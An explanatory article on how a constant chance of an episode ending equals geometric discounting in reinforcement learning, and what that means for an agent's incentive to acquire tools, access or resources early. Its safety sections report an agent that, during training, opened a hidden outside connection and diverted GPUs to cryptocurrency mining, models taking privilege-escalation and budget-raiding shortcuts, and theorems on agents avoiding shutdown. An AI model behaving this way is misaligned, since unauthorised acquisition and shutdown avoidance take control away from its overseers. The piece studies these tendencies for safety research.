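# Random episode endings in reinforcement learning, and what they do to the payoff of early resource acquisition

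## What is a random episode ending, and why would it affect early acquisition?

Reinforcement learning is a method of training computer programs by trial and error. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment such as a video game or a computer terminal. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the environment's current state and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. Over many rounds of practice, training makes the agent more likely to choose actions that lead to more reward.

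The agent trains in episodes, each of which is one run in its environment over which the reward adds up. The environment then resets for the next episode. An episode has a random ending when chance determines when it stops, so it may end without warning. Random endings do the most to reduce the payoff of behaviour that takes time now and earns reward later.

### A miner and a pickaxe

Suppose an agent earns 1 point of reward for each unit of stone it mines. With bare hands, it mines one unit per step. It can instead spend its first ten steps making a pickaxe, which earns nothing, and then mine three units per step for the rest of the episode. Making the pickaxe is an example of early acquisition, also called instrumental investment, which means spending steps that earn nothing now to gain tools, resources or access that raise reward later.

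A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each state. "Dig at once" is one policy here, and "make the pickaxe, then dig" is another. The return is the total reward of an episode. If the episode lasts 40 steps, digging at once returns 40 points and making the pickaxe first returns 90. If it lasts 12 steps, the returns are 12 and 6. When outcomes depend on chance, the learner compares policies by their expected return, which is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Suppose half of all episodes last 12 steps and half last 40, and the agent cannot tell which kind it is in. Digging at once then has an expected return of 26, and making the pickaxe first has one of 48. Early acquisition can therefore still be the better choice when the ending is uncertain, depending on how likely short episodes are and how much the tool adds in long ones.

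Most learners weight rewards using a discount factor, γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight of a reward once for each step of delay. The return becomes R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ and so on, where R₁ is the reward from the first step. With γ = 0.9, a point that arrives at the eleventh step counts for about 0.35 of a point that arrives at the first. An agent is short-sighted when γ is close to 0 and gives distant rewards nearly their full weight when γ is close to 1. One reason for discounting, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, is that it keeps the return finite in tasks that never end, provided the rewards are bounded. But *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) observes that practitioners commonly keep γ below 1 to prioritize short-term rewards, even when episodes have a maximum length and the return would be finite anyway.

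The pickaxe has real counterparts in a well-known test for learning agents, finding a diamond in the video game Minecraft. The player has to gather materials and craft a series of tools before reaching the depths where diamonds lie. In the version that *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (2022) describes, the agent received a reward each time it obtained the next item on a list of required items. Making a tool on that list therefore earned an immediate reward, and to that extent was not early acquisition. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) used a similar scheme but rewarded each item only once per episode, even though the agent had to collect some of them several times to reach the next milestone. Collecting the repeat items was early acquisition in the strict sense, because they earned no immediate reward and led to reward only through what the agent could build with them.

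The opposite extreme from rewarding each step is an outcome reward, which the agent receives only for completing the task. Developers often train language models this way on mathematics and programming problems, with an automatic check of the final answer. Preparation earns no reward of its own, so an agent that installs a better tool or obtains a password gains from it only if the episode lasts long enough for the agent to complete the task.

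### Why the habit worries safety researchers

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their builders explicitly counteracted the tendency. The example in Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play if it is turned off, so it has a reason to prevent that, and more energy and matter would help it play, as they would help with nearly any other goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this idea the instrumental convergence thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis is that certain intermediate aims raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's list of these aims includes self-preservation, better technology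 and resources. The worry about training is that if reinforcement learning rewards an agent, over millions of episodes, for first securing tools and access and for staying in operation, the agent could learn these as general habits and carry them into settings where nobody wants them.

Time preference has been part of this argument for years, mostly in footnotes. In one, Bostrom lists "a very high discount rate that strongly discourages investment" among the reasons a powerful agent might not develop a technology. According to the next footnote, however, an agent that discounts the future exponentially need not ever stop acquiring resources, because the discount shrinks the present cost of a later acquisition along with its benefit. Discounting makes an investment less attractive when the benefit comes after the cost, but postponing both by the same amount doesn't change whether the investment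 is worthwhile.

The first formal theory in this area has a similar condition. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved that in many environments where something can shut the agent down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. They conjectured, but did not prove, that this extends to hoarding resources at the expense of others. They stated the conjecture for γ close to 1, which means that far-off rewards count almost in full for the agent. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) criticises the conjecture for lacking extended argument.

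The evidence on whether training produces such behaviour is mixed. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on a language-model agent called ROME, describes the most vivid case. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, and the developers traced it to particular episodes of reinforcement learning. The agent had opened a hidden connection to an outside machine and, in another instance, had diverted graphics processors to mining cryptocurrency. It had not been prompted to do either, and its tasks did not require them. The developers call these acts "instrumental side effects", but their account does not show that the coins or the connection ever led to any reward, so it is hard to say whether the agent's acquisitions were an investment.

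Measurements on other models are less alarming. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models office-like computing tasks that each included a tempting shortcut, such as moving credits from another team's budget or running a job under an account with higher privileges. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, about 5%, and two of the ten models accounted for two thirds of those cases. Blocking the legitimate route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points. Because the models were already fully trained, the results cannot show which stage of training the behaviour came from.

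Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, followed one model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. They gave the same 76 test items to 16 saved versions and had another model judge whether each answer contained worrying reasoning, such as reasoning about evading shutdown or hacking. The share of answers that did was 25% after the model had learned to imitate examples and 38% after preference tuning. It peaked at 46% early in reinforcement learning, then fell to 12% in the final version. Most of the rise came before reinforcement learning began, and with so few items the further rise to 46% may be noise. The later fall is better supported. But the test measures what a model writes in reply to a prompt, which is quite different from observing whether it acquires resources over a long task. Alparslan and colleagues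 also suggest that training against narrow, checkable answers may encourage power-seeking less than broader kinds of reinforcement learning do.

None of this shows how strong the habit is in today's agents, but it gives developers a reason to ask which features of a training environment make early acquisition advantageous. Episode length is an obvious candidate.

### How an episode can end

A fixed limit is a maximum number of steps that is the same in every episode. Similarly, candidates in a school exam know that it lasts three hours, so they can judge whether twenty minutes of planning is worthwhile. Fixed limits are common in reinforcement learning, partly because frequent resets expose the agent to more varied situations.

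An independent ending comes at a time that the agent's actions cannot affect. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) gives the examples of a person shutting down a robot and an engine failing because of the weather. In the simplest version, the termination probability h is the same at every step, however long the episode has already run. This is a geometric ending, and the mean episode length is 1/h steps. With h = 0.05, the miner gets 20 steps on average, but some episodes stop after two and a few go on past 80.

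A controllable ending is one whose timing or probability the agent's actions can change. For example, a driver who speeds is more likely to crash and cut the journey short. Pardo and colleagues built a small task with this kind of ending, in which a car stuck in a queue can wait safely or try to overtake, and each attempt has a 10% chance of a collision that ends the episode. The shutdown of Dewanto and Gallagher's robot would also become controllable if the robot could hide from the person with the switch or persuade that person not to use it.

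Many tasks combine these kinds of ending. In the Minecraft environment of *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, an episode ended when the player died or reached a fixed limit of 36,000 steps, which is half an hour of play. Death is largely controllable, and a player who first finds food and armour will usually survive longer. Early acquisition can therefore lengthen the episode as well as raise the reward per step.

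Developers can also introduce randomness on purpose with a random time limit, a maximum number of steps that the training software draws from a chosen distribution for each episode. They then have to decide whether to tell the agent the limit. A miner that knows the limit can make a pickaxe only in long episodes, while one that doesn't has to decide whether to make it without knowing how long it will be useful.

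### A weight and an event

An explicit discount and a random ending both seem to count against making the pickaxe, but the discount is part of the learner's objective, while the random ending is an event in the environment. A programmer sets the discount factor in the training code, and the mine stays the same. The miner can still work all 40 steps and dig 90 units of stone, but the last units count for very little in the objective. With a random ending, every unit the miner digs counts in full, but some episodes stop while the pickaxe is half made, so the miner never digs the later stone.

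Writers often move between discounting and random episode endings without comment. Kevin Murphy's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents the discount factor γ as reflecting an assumption that the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at the next step. *A Constrained Randomized Shortest-Paths Framework for Optimal Exploration* (2018) describes discounting both as a shrinking weight on future costs and as a small chance at each step that "the contract is cancelled, the agent is killed". The paper notes that these two readings are equivalent in the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, but not in the modified model it develops.

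Random endings and a discount factor probably differ in other practical ways too. An agent may be able to detect or delay an event that ends the episode, but it can't influence a discount factor set in the training code. Random endings also give the learner less experience of late steps, because fewer episodes reach them. The learning software must also register the ending correctly. Gymnasium's *Handling Time Limits*, a guide to a widely used library of training environments, distinguishes termination, where the episode reaches an end that belongs to the task, from truncation, where something outside the task cuts it off. Older versions of the library sent the same signal for both. A learner that treats a cut-off as an interruption may fill in the rewards it expects would have followed, and so still count the value of resources it never got to use.

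Suppose a developer leaves the rewards undiscounted and gives every step a fixed chance of ending the episode. Does the miner face the same choice about the pickaxe as it would under a discount factor, and would training produce the same miner?

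## Why does a constant chance of ending equal geometric discounting?

Suppose every step carries the same chance h of ending the episode, and the agent can't affect that chance. Each policy's expected undiscounted return then equals the return it would have in an endless episode with a discount factor of γ = 1 − h, so the same policy is best in both cases. Training may not find that policy, because the learner has only a limited sample of episodes to work from, not the expected return itself.

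### The derivation

Let chance decide at the close of each step whether the episode goes on. The first step always takes place, so the agent always receives its reward, R₁. It receives R₂ only if the episode survives one draw, which has probability 1 − h, or γ. To receive R₃ it needs the episode to survive two draws in a row, which has probability γ × γ = γ². In general, the probability that the episode is still running t steps after the first is

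S(t) = γ^t

where S is known as the survival function.

Now fix a policy, and let E[R₃] stand for the average third reward it would earn if nothing ever cut an episode short. With random endings, the agent receives a third reward in only a fraction γ² of episodes. Those episodes are not special in any other way, because the draws have nothing to do with the state of the mine or with what the agent does in it. The third reward therefore averages E[R₃] among them too, and contributes γ²E[R₃] to the expected return. Adding up the contributions of all the steps gives, for an episode of random length L,

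E[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_L] = E[R₁] + γE[R₂] + γ²E[R₃] + …

On the left is the expected plain sum under the random ending, and on the right is the discounted return of an endless episode.

*Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Fox, 2016) derives the same equation by grouping episodes by length. An episode lasts n steps with probability hγ^(n−1). The expected return is the sum, over all lengths, of each length's probability times its total reward. R₃ is part of the total for every episode of three or more steps, and the probabilities of those lengths add up to γ², so R₃ has weight γ² in the expected return. Collecting the terms for every reward in this way gives the discounted sum.

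*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) instead builds the ending into the environment. It multiplies the probability of every move between states by γ, so the agent has a 1 − γ chance of dying at each step. The undiscounted value of any action in the modified environment then equals its discounted value in the original one.

It makes little difference whether the draw comes before or after each step. If it comes before, even the first reward is uncertain, and every weight is multiplied by one extra factor of γ. This shrinks all expected returns in the same proportion and does not change their order.

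### A check with the miner

If h = 5%, then γ = 0.95 and episodes last 20 steps on average. The chance that an episode is still running is 60% ten steps after the first, 36% after twenty and 13% after forty. It falls to one half after about 13.5 steps, the same delay at which a discount factor of 0.95 halves the weight of a reward. The mean is higher than this because a few episodes are very long, and about 62% of episodes end before their twentieth step.

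The miner digs one unit per step with bare hands, and episodes last 20 steps on average, so its expected return is 20 units. The discounted sum 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … is also 20.

Making the pickaxe takes ten steps, and about 59.9% of episodes continue beyond that. Because the chance of ending is the same at every step, those episodes run for another 20 steps on average. The miner digs three units per step, for an average of 60 units in those episodes, so the expected return is 0.599 × 60, or about 35.9 units. Under the explicit discount, the miner earns three units per step from the eleventh step onwards, and the discounted return is 3 × (0.95¹⁰ + 0.95¹¹ + …), which is also about 35.9 units.

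However, the discounted miner scores 35.9 in every episode, while the miner with the random ending scores nothing in 40% of episodes and well over 100 in some others.

### From Shapley to the textbooks

The idea goes back to Lloyd Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953), which introduced the first general dynamic model of a game, according to Solan and Vieille's retrospective *Stochastic games* (2015). In Shapley's model, two players move through a finite set of positions. Each round, they choose their moves at the same time, and one pays the other an amount that depends on the position and the moves. Chance then either takes them to a new position or ends the game.

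Shapley required a positive chance of stopping after every combination of moves in every position, because the payoff was the plain sum of all payments, which might not otherwise converge to a finite value. The lecture notes *Shapley's Stochastic Games* (Kalogiannis, 2021) show that if no payment exceeds M and the stopping chance never falls below s, the expected total is at most M + (1 − s)M + (1 − s)²M + …, which equals M/s. For a miner who digs at most three units per step, with a 5% chance of the episode ending each time, the expected total is at most 60 units.

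The original version of this model had no discounting. According to *Exact Algorithms for Solving Stochastic Games* (Hansen, Koucký and colleagues, 2012), Shapley observed that one could restate it by letting play go on forever and multiplying a reward at time t by γ^t. Later writers adopted this restatement so widely that many now call these games "discounted stochastic games".

The operations researcher Cyrus Derman noted the equivalence for a single decision maker in 1970. It is also Proposition 5.3.1 in Martin Puterman's 1994 textbook on Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model behind reinforcement learning. Dewanto and Gallagher restate the proposition for every starting state and every policy that doesn't change over time. In their version, the episode ends when the agent moves to a state that it can never leave and that gives no reward, which happens with probability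 1 − γ at each step.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons*, Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte (2025) give a short proof of a lemma that if an episode's length follows a geometric distribution with parameter 1 − γ, maximising the undiscounted sum of rewards is equivalent to maximising the discounted sum over infinitely many steps. They conclude that infinite-horizon problems "can in fact be seen as problems that are finite with probability one". Fox goes further and calls it a mistake to think of the discounted setting as having an infinite horizon. That seems too strong, since the equivalence holds in both directions, but it usefully corrects the habit of treating γ as a mere technical convenience.

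### What the equivalence depends on

One step in the proof by Ribera Borrell and colleagues requires the ending to be independent of the policy, but most of their paper is about cases where it isn't, such as a robot whose episode stops when it reaches a target. Suppose, for example, that the miner can dig in a tunnel, at 1.5 units per step with a 10% chance of a fatal collapse at each step, or in the open, at 1 unit per step with a 2% chance that the episode ends. The tunnel yields 15 units on average and the open ground yields 50, but any single discount factor γ would favor the tunnel, because it yields more at each step.

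Discounting can still partly work when the chance of ending varies between states, if the discount factor varies too. Gimbert and Zielonka (2010), in *Blackwell-Optimal Strategies in Priority Mean-Payoff Games*, give each state its own discount factor and multiply the factors along the path of play. According to *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* (2018), Shapley had already noted that similar methods work when the chance of stopping depends on the state and the players' actions. But an agent that chooses its states then also chooses how heavily future rewards count, which an ordinary discount factor does not allow.

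Independence also means that the agent can't have advance warning of the random cut. If the miner made the pickaxe only in episodes it knew would be long, its rewards would be correlated with episode length, and the surviving episodes would no longer be a representative sample. The condition applies only to the random cut. An episode may also end because the agent has completed its task, and the derivation still holds if every step after completion counts as zero reward.

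The weights are geometric only if the rate is constant. If the rate varies but the ending is still independent and unannounced, the reward that arrives t steps after the first still has weight S(t), but S(t) is no longer γ^t. Fedus and colleagues point out that even a fixed rate produces a non-geometric curve if the agent doesn't know the rate.

The equivalence requires that stopping add no reward that depends on what the agent holds at that point. Suppose the trainer gives 40 points for holding a pickaxe when the episode ends. Each step reached has a 5% chance of being the last, so the bonus adds an expected 0.05 × 40 = 2 points for each one that ends with the pickaxe in hand. Making the pickaxe then earns reward apart from the stone it helps mine, so the discounted sum of stone no longer describes the miner's problem. A learner also breaks this condition if it adds an estimate of the rewards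 that would have followed the stop.

Finally, the agent must care only about the expected sum. Standard reinforcement learning meets this condition by construction, but a risk-averse agent does not. Suppose an agent values a total score at its square root, so that going from 0 to 1 point matters as much as going from 1 to 4, and the pickaxe takes twelve steps to make instead of ten. Under an explicit discount of 0.95, the agent is guaranteed 32.4 points if it makes the pickaxe and 20 if it digs at once, so it makes the pickaxe. Under a 5% random ending, the averages are still 32.4 and 20, but 46% of episodes end before the pickaxe has dug anything. The average square root is about 3.75 with the pickaxe and 4.00 without, so the agent digs at once. A risk-averse agent can therefore reject an early investment that it would make under explicit discounting.

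This problem also arises in economics experiments with people, which often simulate endlessly repeated games by continuing to another round with a fixed probability and paying participants for every round they played. *A note on payments in the lab for infinite horizon dynamic games* (Chandrasekhar and Xandri, 2022) shows that this reproduces the discounted game only if participants are indifferent to risk. Even slight risk aversion can change the predicted behaviour, partly because participants keep the money they earned in earlier rounds. The paper cites a survey of leading journals in which 56% of studies paid for all rounds.

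### Discounts, penalties and final scores

If an episode can end at random and the training code also discounts rewards, the discount factor is multiplied by the probability of continuing. Suppose a developer keeps γ = 0.99 and adds a 5% chance of ending at each step. A reward t steps away is discounted by 0.99^t and has a 0.95^t probability of arriving, so the combined factor is 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405 per step. The weight of a reward halves after about 11.3 steps, compared with 69 steps for the explicit discount alone. Compared with the 5% chance of ending alone, the miner's expected discounted return falls from 20 to 16.8 with bare hands and from 35.9 to 27.3 with the pickaxe. To get a combined factor of 0.95 while keeping γ = 0.99, the developer would set the chance of ending at about 4%, since 0.95/0.99 is roughly 0.96.

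A constant penalty for ending doesn't change how policies rank if the agent's actions don't affect when the episode ends. Every episode ends eventually, so a penalty of 100 points lowers every policy's expected return by 100. The miner's expected returns become −80 with bare hands and −64.1 with the pickaxe, and the gap is unchanged. If rewards are also explicitly discounted, a later penalty counts for less, but its timing has the same distribution under every policy, so the expected deduction is still equal. If the agent can postpone or avoid the ending, the penalty can give it a reason to do so.

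The equivalence has another form, in which the agent receives a single score, for the state it has reached when the episode stops. The chance of stopping exactly t steps after the first is (1 − γ)γ^t, so the expected final score is

(1 − γ) × (score₁ + γ·score₂ + γ²·score₃ + …)

which is the discounted sum of the scores at each step, scaled down by 1 − γ. Gimbert and Zielonka describe discounted games this way and attribute the reading to Shapley, although in the 1953 model as Hansen and colleagues present it, the payments accumulate round by round.

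Suppose the score is the number of units that the miner dug in its last step. Digging with bare hands always scores 1, which is 0.05 × 20. Making a pickaxe first scores 3 if the episode gets past the ten steps of toolmaking and 0 if it doesn't, for an average of about 1.8, which is 0.05 × 35.9. The pickaxe policy still ranks higher, even though the trainer looked at only one step of each episode. If the trainer instead scores the whole pile of stone at the end, the expected score is the expected return, 20 or 35.9, without the factor of 0.05.

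To deal with risk aversion in laboratory experiments, Chandrasekhar and Xandri recommend paying participants only for the last round. A participant paid for one round has no running total to protect, so risk aversion applies only to the amounts within that round. The participant's expected satisfaction is then proportional to the discounted sum of the satisfaction that each round's payment would bring, as the theoretical game assumes. They prove that no other payment scheme achieves this for every game in the broad class they study.

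## When does early acquisition pay if the episode may end at any step?

Suppose an agent can earn a points per step by working at once. Alternatively, it can spend k steps on setup that earns nothing and then earn b points per step until the episode ends. Working at once has an expected return of a/h, because episodes last 1/h steps on average. A fraction γ^k of episodes outlast the setup, and those run for another 1/h steps on average, so setting up first has an expected return of γ^k × b/h. The 1/h cancels, and setup pays exactly when

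γ^k > a/b

The left side is the chance that the episode outlasts the setup, and the right side is the old earning rate divided by the new one. If setup takes ten steps and doubles the rate, the agent needs a better than even chance of finishing it, so h must be below about 6.7%. The miner's pickaxe triples the rate, so the chance only has to be better than one in three, and making the pickaxe is worthwhile if h is below about 10.4%.

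In general, the critical termination probability is 1 − (a/b)^(1/k). Setup pays below it and working at once pays above it.

| Setup time | b = 1.1a | b = 1.5a | b = 2a | b = 3a | b = 10a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 9.1% | 33.3% | 50.0% | 66.7% | 90.0% |
| 5 steps | 1.9% | 7.8% | 12.9% | 19.7% | 36.9% |
| 10 steps | 0.9% | 4.0% | 6.7% | 10.4% | 20.6% |
| 20 steps | 0.5% | 2.0% | 3.4% | 5.3% | 10.9% |
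| 50 steps | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 4.5% |
| 100 steps | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.1% | 2.3% |

Doubling the setup time roughly halves the critical rate, and the gain must be squared to make up for it. For example, a tool that takes 20 steps to make must multiply earnings by nine to be as robust as one that takes ten steps and triples them. Slow, modest improvements therefore stop being worthwhile at much lower ending rates than quick, large ones. This is a problem for safety because some of the acquisitions that worry people most, such as a password that opens a whole server, could be both quick and large.

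The mean episode length is a poor guide to whether setup is worthwhile. With h = 10%, the average episode lasts ten steps, as long as the pickaxe takes to make, and 65% of episodes end before the pickaxe has dug anything. Yet making it has the higher expected return, 10.5 units against 10, because the episodes that last beyond that point run for another ten steps on average at triple the rate. So small an advantage is hard to detect because returns vary so much between episodes. A learner would need about 11,000 episodes of each policy before the difference reached twice its standard error.

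If the agent earns c points per step during setup, with c less than a, the condition for setup to pay becomes γ^k > (a − c)/(b − c). For a miner that picks up half a unit of loose stone per step while making the pickaxe, setup pays if the chance of finishing is above 20%, and the critical rate rises from 10.4% to 14.9%. Small rewards during setup can therefore cancel much of the effect of a random ending.

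### Why there is no final stretch

A geometric ending is memoryless. After s steps, the chance of lasting another t steps is γ^(s+t)/γ^s = γ^t, which doesn't depend on s. At h = 5%, a miner that has dug with bare hands for 100 steps can still expect 20 more, just as it could at the start. The test γ^k > a/b doesn't depend on elapsed time either, so it has the same result at every step. Under a known fixed limit, by contrast, there is a point after which too few steps remain for a new tool to make up for the time spent making it.

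The agent also gains nothing by postponing a worthwhile investment. If it works for d steps and then sets up, its expected return is a weighted average of the returns from never setting up and from setting up at once, with weights 1 − γ^d and γ^d, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. At h = 5%, digging for ten steps before starting on the pickaxe lowers the miner's expected return from 35.9 units to 29.5. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) makes a similar now-or-never argument about an agent that could disable its off switch.

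The answer changes as the setup nears completion, because fewer unrewarded steps remain. At h = 12%, the miner shouldn't start on a pickaxe, since its chance of finishing is only 28%. But if it has already done two of the ten steps, it should continue, because its chance of finishing is 36%, which is above the required third. An agent that happens to take the first steps of an acquisition during training, or that starts an episode with some of the work done, can therefore have good reason to finish even if starting from scratch wouldn't be worthwhile.

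### When only the finished task earns reward

An outcome reward provides no stream of earnings to increase, so preparation helps only by making success more likely or faster. Suppose a successful plan earns 1 point at the end of step τ, provided the episode has survived the random draw at the end of every step, including step τ. The plan's value is the success rate it would have without random endings, times the average of γ^τ over the attempts that would succeed.

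Suppose an agent can attempt a task directly, which takes 12 steps and has a 60% chance of success, or prepare first, which takes 20 steps in all and raises the chance to 90%. If the episode ends with probability h at each step and γ = 1 − h, the direct route succeeds with probability 0.6 × γ^12 and the prepared one with probability 0.9 × γ^20. Preparation is better when γ^8 > 2/3, which means h is below about 4.9%. At h = 2%, the agent completes the task 47% of the time by the direct route and 60% of the time by the prepared one. At 5% the two are almost equal, at 32.4% and 32.3%, and at 10% the direct route is better, at 17% against 11%.

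Random endings frequent enough to discourage preparation also make direct attempts fail more often. At the critical rate, 46% of direct attempts end before step 12 is complete, so even an agent that never prepares succeeds about 33% of the time instead of 60%. Only the difference in length between the two routes affects which one is better, but their full length determines how many attempts are cut short. If the routes took 200 and 208 steps, the critical rate would still be 4.9%, but almost no episode would reach the end of either.

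Preparation has the advantage at low h only because the calculation assumes that the agent gets one attempt. Suppose the agent can try again after a failure, each attempt takes 12 steps, and the eight steps of preparation are needed only once. The direct route then takes 20 steps on average to succeed, the prepared route takes 21.3, and the direct route is better at every positive h.

Variation in finishing time also matters. A plan that is equally likely to take four steps or 20 has the same mean length as one that always takes 12. At h = 5%, the expectation of γ^τ is 0.59 for the variable plan and 0.54 for the steady one, because the gain from finishing early outweighs the loss from finishing late. A random ending therefore favours risking a late finish for the chance of an early one, including by searching for a resource that might make an early finish possible.

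Random endings encourage an agent to acquire resources that shorten its task. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and succeeds 90% of the time, and the agent can use four steps to find a password that cuts the remaining work to ten. Without random endings or discounting, the password is worth nothing, because the agent succeeds equally often either way. At h = 5%, finding it raises the chance of completing the task from 32% to 44%. Some of the shortcuts that Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko offered to their models, such as running a job under an account with higher privileges, would become more attractive in the same way if they saved steps.

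### Power-seeking theorems and the discount factor

The miner has one known reward function. The formal theory of power-seeking is about what would be optimal across many possible reward functions, and the discount factor matters there in a different way. Turner and colleagues define the POWER of a state, which they write in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word, as

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

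Here R(s) is the reward in state s, and V*(s, γ) is the highest discounted return an agent could get from there. E averages over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves only future reward, and the factor in front turns the total into an average per step. A state has high POWER if an agent starting there could do well at many goals.

Turner's post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* (Markov decision processes) illustrates this with a choice between eating candy and waiting. An agent that eats the candy stays in that state forever. An agent that waits can choose between a chocolate bar and hugging a friend on the next step, and then stays in the state it chose. Each state has a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1. When γ is close to 0, only the next state matters, and waiting is optimal for half of all reward functions. When γ is close to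 1, only the final state matters, and waiting is optimal for two thirds of reward functions because it leads to two of the three final states.

For values of γ in between, the share is (3 + γ)/6, which follows from a worked example in an early version of the paper by Turner and colleagues. A 5% chance of ending at each step lowers the share from 66.7% to 65.8%, and a 50% chance lowers it to 58%. Random endings have little effect here because the delay is a single step.

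The theorems fall into two groups. One group holds for every γ. If the possible futures after one action include a copy of all the possible futures after another, with the states relabelled, then the action with more options is at least as likely to be optimal for most reward functions. "Most" means that if you take any distribution over reward functions and shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one. The copy has to match in timing as well as in shape. This condition fails if the extra options open up only after ten steps, so these theorems don't cover the pickaxe.

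The other group drops the timing requirement but applies in the limit as γ approaches 1. In that limit, only the states or cycles where the agent can remain indefinitely matter, and optimal policies tend to head for the larger collection of them. Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can't leave, so avoiding it is optimal for most reward functions. In the early version of their paper, Turner and colleagues apply this to a small textbook environment with eleven states where the agent could stay, including one that represents shutdown. If rewards are independent and identically distributed, avoiding shutdown is optimal for 10/11 of reward functions, however complicated the necessary precautions are.

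That last clause depends on perfect patience. The strict results still hold when γ is close enough to 1, because POWER and the chance of being optimal change continuously with γ, but how close it must be depends on the environment. Turner and colleagues also prove that if an agent must pass through a k-step corridor with no choices, its POWER at the start is (1 − γ^k) times the average reward plus γ^k times its POWER at the far end. The weight γ^k on the options beyond the corridor is the same quantity as in the payback test.

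The same weights show how much a random ending would weaken the shutdown result. Suppose avoiding shutdown takes ten steps of precautions, after which the agent can choose among ten final states. Suppose also that all rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. As h approaches 0, avoidance is optimal for 91% of reward functions. The share is 74% at h = 5% and 54% at h = 20%. It never falls below half, because the steps spent on precautions earn as much on average as being shut down. If those steps earn nothing, like the steps spent on a pickaxe, the share is 54% at h = 5% and drops below half once h exceeds 5.8%. So whether random endings can reverse the tendency or only weaken it depends on whether the agent gives up reward while acquiring resources.

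The reward function can also undo the effect of a shorter horizon. Turner and colleagues prove that for any reward function and any γ, one can construct another reward function with the same optimal policies at a different γ. One way is to multiply the value of the best available next state by the difference between the two discount factors, and add the result to the current state's reward. When the new γ is lower, this rewards the agent early for being in a good position. Developers do something similar when they reward milestones, as in the Minecraft competitions. A random ending combined with milestone rewards may therefore leave an agent's best policy just as acquisitive as before.

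An optimal agent won't necessarily move toward the state with more POWER, because extra options are worth the time only if the agent is likely to use them. In an example from Turner and colleagues, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet the first action is optimal for only a third of reward functions. The first keeps three final states within reach and the second keeps two of the same three, so the first is a detour unless the extra state is the best.

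### Where POWER lies at different horizons

Discounting also changes which positions give an agent POWER. In an example from Turner's post, two roommates agree that one will choose today's ice cream shop and the other will decide where they live next year. The first roommate has more POWER when γ is close to 0, and the second has more when γ is close to 1.

Researchers have measured this shift in gridworlds, which are simple mazes made of square cells. They drew many reward functions at random, computed the best policy for each, and averaged the results to find each cell's POWER. In an open three-by-three grid, the centre had more POWER than the corners. In a larger maze with γ = 0.01, POWER was lowest at dead ends and highest at junctions, and it was roughly the same at every junction because almost nothing beyond the next move counted. With γ = 0.99, POWER was concentrated in a few cells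 near the middle of the maze, from which an agent could reach any other cell fairly quickly. The pattern was similar in an irregular grid of 220 cells.

These results suggest that shorter horizons make agents value local advantages instead of global ones, which might reduce competition for the few positions that matter to everyone. But the short-sighted cases are extreme. If γ = 0.01 represented random endings, each step would have a 99% chance of being the last, and no useful training environment could work that way. The experiments also computed how valuable positions are to agents that already act optimally. No agents were trained with random endings, so the experiments didn't show whether a shorter horizon made agents acquire less.

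### Doubts about the theorems

Having more options is also different from having more resources. Turner and colleagues' conjecture about hoarding resources is hard even to state in their model. In a review posted under Turner's article, John Wentworth objected that a standard MDP treats the whole world as one undivided object. Such a model has no separate parts that could count as resources, and no natural way to describe several agents competing for them.

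An older model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015) does include resources. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) examines it in detail. The model divides the universe into regions, and at each step the agent decides how much to invest in each one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that an agent indifferent to a region will strip that region of resources whenever doing so lets the agent achieve more elsewhere. The agent maximises an undiscounted sum over a fixed number of steps, so there is no risk of the episode ending early. With a constant chance of ending at each step, the value of resources that took k steps to extract would be multiplied by γ^k, and some of this stripping would no longer be worthwhile.

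In a note added to the post in May 2023, Turner calls the work "correct in its narrow technical claims" but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gives a "cripplingly unrealistic picture" of how reward functions work in reinforcement learning. The theorems assume an agent that maximises its reward function. In training, however, reward strengthens some behaviour and weakens other behaviour, and the resulting agent need not have reward as its goal. This objection also applies to the payback threshold, which identifies the better policy but doesn't show that training will produce it.

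Later work relies less on the assumption that agents act optimally. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli show that similar tendencies arise in many kinds of decision-maker, including some that choose partly at random, provided that changing a parameter such as the reward function can redirect their choices towards different outcomes. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) argue that an agent that has learned a goal compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes from this work that power-seeking is "proven or measured" wherever proof and measurement are currently possible, but cautions against inferring the behaviour of trained policies from that of optimal ones.

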